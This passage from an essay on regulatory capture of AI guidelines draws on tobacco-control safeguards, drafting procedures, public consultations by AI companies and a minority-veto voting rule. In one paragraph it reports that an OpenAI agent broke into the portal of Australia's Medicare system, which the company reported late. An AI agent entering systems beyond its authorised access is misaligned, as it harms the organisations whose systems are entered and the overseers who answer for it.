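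In principle, such a body could do two things that the White House document does not. It could require the three companies to show one another their test results, so that they no longer had to guess about each other and were no longer tempted to skip tests for an ordinary launch. It could also impose agreed penalties, such as a large deposit that a member would lose by breaking the rules. Both measures could break competition law, though, because rivals who agree to delay their products are restricting supply, even if they do it for a good reason.

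The founders' interests are a more serious problem. One of the body's planned tasks is to define how companies should report incidents. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. According to Görgen, OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and days later omitted the case from a list of incidents published with its own reporting protocol. Görgen writes as a critic of the companies, and there may be an innocent explanation for the omission. But a company just embarrassed by a late report would benefit from a generous deadline, and the other two founders might need the same leniency one day. Smaller developers and the organisations whose systems the agents entered would want a short deadline, but nothing in Görgen's account suggests that they were invited to the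 meetings.

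## Whether drafting procedures can make capture harder

The three developers planning a standards body could invite smaller firms to their meetings, publish each draft and let somebody else pay the staff. People who think capture is mainly a flaw of procedure expect such steps to help. Others blame unequal power, and expect a very rich company or a worried defence ministry to get its way under any procedure. Wei and colleagues, who think procedure can help, recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stricter transparency and ethics requirements, and better access for civil society. Such safeguards have been tested longest in tobacco control, where governments wrote them into a treaty years before anybody proposed them for AI.

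### The tobacco precedent

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty obliges governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. WHO's 2008 *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* recommend that officials deal with tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public whenever possible. Governments should reject any voluntary code the industry offers in place of law. Nobody who works for the industry should sit on a body that sets tobacco policy, and officials should sell their tobacco shares.

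These rules block private lobbying, the use of weak promises to avoid legislation, and industry control of the agenda. If the EU had followed them for its AI code of practice, officials could still have met developers separately when they needed technical advice, but they would have had to disclose records of those meetings. The White House could not have signed its Joint Commitment with AI companies, since the rules do not allow any non-binding agreement with the industry.

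Most governments have not done what the guidelines recommend. *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) cites an analysis that found only 16% of the recommendations in effect, and describes limited evidence that the measures work at national level. Part of the difficulty is that officials elsewhere in government learn to consult everybody affected and to treat business as a partner. Trade officials who meet every other industry may not see why they should refuse to meet this one.

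Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization*, studied 17 Indian states that had adopted their own versions of Article 5.3. Only six or seven had a working committee to oversee the policy. In nine states, hardly anyone outside the health department knew the policy existed. AI rules could easily have the same problem. If only a digital ministry had to record its meetings with developers, the developers could take their requests to the economics ministry.

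Expose Tobacco's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) reports that interference worsened in 46 countries since the previous edition and eased in 34. Only 14 of the 100 countries surveyed had a register of lobbyists. The scores are not a neutral measure, because campaign groups compile them. The results are discouraging, but they are better evidence of governments' failure to adopt the safeguards than of how well the safeguards work.

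The tobacco rules also rest on the premise that the industry's interests can never be reconciled with the public's, which does not fit AI. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, whereas an AI system may help a doctor find a tumour. Excluding AI developers completely would deprive drafters of knowledge they need. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a summary of research by Birhane and colleagues, draws a narrower lesson from campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies. It mentions calls to separate public from private interests and to make rules on contact between government and industry binding. Governments could adopt such rules for AI without assuming that every developer's interests conflict with the public's.

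### Who sits at the table

A limit on company seats prevents industry from outvoting everyone else. In the EU expert group of 2018, industry held 37 of the 56 places by SOMO's count. A one-third limit would have left it with 18, too few to win a vote alone. But a limit has much less effect in a group that works by consensus, because one determined company can hold up a text on its own. For the limit to matter, the group also needs a rule for deciding without unanimity.

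A person's employer also doesn't show all their interests. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars to advise the state on AI. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. It lists all its leaders and writers under universities or a think tank, the Carnegie Endowment. One of the leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had also co-founded an AI company, World Labs. Her company ties may not have influenced the report, but a limit on company employees would have missed them if it were based only on university posts. The tobacco guidelines deal with this problem by requiring everyone involved, including consultants, to disclose conflicts of interest.

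Strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave few people qualified to draft guidelines, since many leading AI researchers have worked for, advised or founded an AI developer. A drafting body could still draw on these researchers' knowledge by hearing them as witnesses and leaving the decisions to others. Its members would need to understand the subject well enough to question them.

### Publishing drafts and reasons

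Publishing each draft makes it harder for a company to get a change made unnoticed. The California group put its draft online in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions. Universities, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The final report, published in June, summarises the criticisms and lists the main changes to each section.

One dispute was over rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Some respondents called these thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly. The final version criticizes relying on training compute alone more strongly than the draft did, and gives technical reasons, including that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. But it does not record who asked for the change or which submissions persuaded the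 writers. A reader who suspected a particular company of influencing the change could check only if that company had published its own submission, as some respondents did.

Bommasani and colleagues withheld names because the feedback form had promised privacy. That promise may have encouraged frank comments from people who feared for their jobs. Future drafters could protect individuals and still name the organisations that asked for each important change.

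Drafters don't have time to explain every minor edit, but they could explain the important ones. When the EU code made discrimination an optional risk, its drafters could have added one sentence saying whether the legal argument had convinced them. Openness may also make it harder for negotiators to compromise once they have taken a public position. Drafters could reduce this problem by holding some discussions in private, then publishing the resulting text with reasons before anyone adopts it.

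### Money, staff and dates

Independent funding is meant to stop companies from deciding which research gets done. The tobacco guidelines warn that industry money can create a conflict even if nobody promises a favour. Public money can support research that companies do not control, but governments have interests too. Britain's decision to shift its AI institute's focus away from bias shows how quickly a public funder can change priorities. Researchers with several funders are less exposed to any one of them.

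A government could also make AI companies pay a levy into a fund they do not control. The companies could then no longer reward a friendly laboratory or punish a critical one. The fund's managers would have that power instead, so the rules for appointing them would matter a great deal.

Technical staff help officials check what companies tell them. If a developer says that a proposed test is impossible, an engineer in the ministry can try it. But such engineers are expensive to keep. An official who hopes to work for a developer may also hesitate to offend it. The tobacco guidelines ask officials to tell their institution if they plan to take an industry job within a set period after leaving.

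A fixed review date makes it harder for the strongest party to choose when to reopen a text. The European Commission proposed changing the AI Act before its main duties on high-risk systems had begun. A scheduled review would not have prevented this, but it would have given opponents of the change a simple reason to ask the Commission to wait. Review dates can also keep a rule from becoming outdated, which happened to the ACM's code between 1992 and 2018.

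The disadvantage of fixed review dates is that every review gives lobbyists another chance to influence the guidelines. A large company can afford to send people to every review, while a small charity may manage only the first. There is little evidence on whether fixed dates reduce capture overall. They seem most useful when the reviewers must also publish what they changed and why.

### Asking the public

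Even honest, independent and well-informed drafters may not share the public's priorities. Some AI companies have therefore asked members of the public to help write rules for their models.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 American adults to draft a constitution for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic combined similar statements, kept those with broad support across opinion groups, and trained a small model on the resulting list.

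Anthropic estimated that the public's list and its own overlapped by about half. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. In tests, the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did about as well at language and mathematics. The effect on Anthropic's products was modest. The company later added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

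In August 2025, OpenAI reported on its own consultation. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked chatbot answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the participants largely agreed with it. The company turned some of the disagreements into proposed amendments, of which it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

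Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have usually used online labour platforms to recruit the people who judge their models' answers. They suggest choosing participants the way organisers choose members of citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected vote for representatives.

Even if participants were better selected, the companies would still control the agenda. Both companies decided what to ask, and neither asked whether it should release a more powerful model. People who rank a fixed list of answers cannot choose one that isn't on it. Each company could also ignore the results, so a consultation could improve its reputation without changing what the company did. A company could limit its own discretion by promising beforehand either to adopt every proposal that reached a certain level of support or to publish its reasons for refusing. It would need to keep some right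 to refuse, because even a large majority may ask for something illegal or cruel.

### A rule for drawing the line

Organisers still have to decide how to count the answers. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect way to rank every option, but a guideline often needs only to separate acceptable options from unacceptable ones. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), funded by the British government research agency ARIA, studies that simpler task. Each person ranks the options and says which are acceptable, and the group may then accept all, some or none of them.

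They give three reasons for a group to withhold consent: too few people approve of the option, it puts a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Their preferred rule, the approval-weighted veto core, deals with the first two. People who all find an option unacceptable can block it together if:

*size of the blocking group ÷ number of people who approve > 1 − share of options that everyone in the group prefers*

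Suppose 100 people consider ten possible rules for police use of face recognition. Eighty approve of the most permissive rule. The other 20, who belong to an ethnic group that the system often misidentifies, all find it unacceptable. They are a quarter as many as the people who approve, so they can block the rule if they all prefer more than three-quarters of the options to it, which means at least eight of the ten. If only 60 people approved, the 20 would be a third as many, and seven better options would be enough. When more than half of the participants disapprove of an option, they can always block it.

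A simple majority threshold would have let the permissive rule through. Dong and colleagues found the same problem in real data. In one dataset, people ranked four AI-written answers to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark answers as unacceptable. For 50 of the prompts, the majority threshold accepted at least one answer that a united minority should have been able to block under the standard of proportional veto power. The new rule accepted no such answers, but its design guarantees that result, so the 50 failures are more informative.

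To cover the third reason, Dong and colleagues add a second step that compares the remaining options with one another. If everybody approves of at least one option, the combined procedure rejects any option that somebody finds unacceptable.

The protection has limits that matter for AI guidelines. With ten options, a group of nine people could not block even the option they liked least, because nine divided by 91 is just under 0.1. Many of the minorities that AI systems harm are smaller than that. A longer list of options would help them, but whoever writes the list can also add options that take away a group's veto. Suppose the 20 people prefer exactly eight of the ten options to the permissive rule. If the police add two even harsher options, the group prefers only eight of twelve and loses its veto.

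A simple threshold avoids that trick because it judges each option separately. But a threshold of 50% gives no minority a veto, and one of 90% lets any 11 people in 100 block an option they only mildly dislike. Dong and colleagues also assume that people answer truthfully, but a well-organised group could call every option except its favourite unacceptable. The rule cannot create trust in the list of options or the participants, but once people have that trust, it is a sensible way to protect minorities.

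### Procedure against power

New Zealand's experience supports doubts that procedures can restrain powerful interests. PHCC, a New Zealand centre that communicates public health research, notes that the country ranked second in the 2023 tobacco index and 53rd in 2025, although the same treaty applied in both years. According to RNZ (2025), the national broadcaster, the index attributes the fall to a government that repealed strong tobacco laws, "citing industry arguments as rationale", and adopted policies that helped the industry. RNZ had also reported on a leaked Philip Morris document that recommended targeting political parties to win favourable rules. The document shows what the company intended but does not show that it caused the repeal. Still, the treaty's safeguards did not stop a government that wanted to change course.

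Military rivalry is even harder to address through drafting procedures, because governments can exempt defence, as they did in the Council of Europe's treaty. Publishing every draft of a civilian guideline would not have stopped the Pentagon from demanding that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

Defenders of procedure can reply that safeguards do not have to defeat a determined government to be worthwhile. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* compares 30 countries and finds that those with more industry interference have weaker tobacco controls and more daily smoking, mainly among men. But a government committed to reducing smoking will probably both resist the industry and pass strict laws, so the comparison cannot show that the safeguards caused the better results.

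Uruguay, the Maldives and Canada were among the countries that improved most in the 2025 index. BMJ's *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025) notes that these countries differ in region and wealth, and concludes that protecting health policy depends on political will. This partly supports the sceptics, because political will is not a procedure. It also counts against the idea that a rich industry always defeats a poorer state.

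The Indian study suggests how a procedure can help officials who already want to resist. Participants told Bhojani and colleagues that the policies had reduced visible interference and enabled some agencies to refuse the industry's money and partnerships. These were impressions from group discussions, and companies may have become more discreet. Still, a junior official who can point to a written rule does not have to win an argument with a powerful company or a superior who wants its donation. Procedures probably help most when officials want to resist but have little power.

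### Six questions for any guideline

Published records also help outsiders judge a guideline afterwards. Most of what they need to know is who drafted it, who paid for it, who saw the drafts, what changed and why, who enforces it, and who may revise it.

It is unclear who paid for the Dumfries House Principles. The September summit took place at the headquarters of The King's Foundation, the King's charity (D'Cruz, 2026, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*). The Ditchley Foundation, which arranged the later talks, depends on donors, but its announcement does not name the funders of this work.

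| Question | EU code of practice | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it? | 13 experts chosen by the Commission, with comments from about 1,000 participants | People from AI companies, government, universities and charities |
| Who paid? | The Commission ran the process, with help from outside consultants | The announcement names no funder |
| Who saw the drafts? | The public saw three drafts; a few companies reportedly saw a later one early | Participants in confidential talks |
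| What changed, and why? | Readers can compare drafts, but the reasons for some important changes are unknown | Neither is public |
| Who enforces it? | The Commission enforces the AI Act, which companies may also satisfy in other ways | Nobody |
| Who may revise it? | The Act tells the Commission's AI Office to encourage reviews | The announcement does not say |

The code does better than the Dumfries House Principles on almost every question, yet there is much stronger evidence that companies captured part of it, largely because its drafts were public and campaigners could compare them with the companies' lobbying papers. Nobody can make the same comparison for the principles, so the lack of evidence that they were captured is only weak evidence that they weren't. The Ditchley Foundation could make the principles easier to judge by naming the funders, saying who may amend the text and,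 if the participants agree, releasing an earlier draft.
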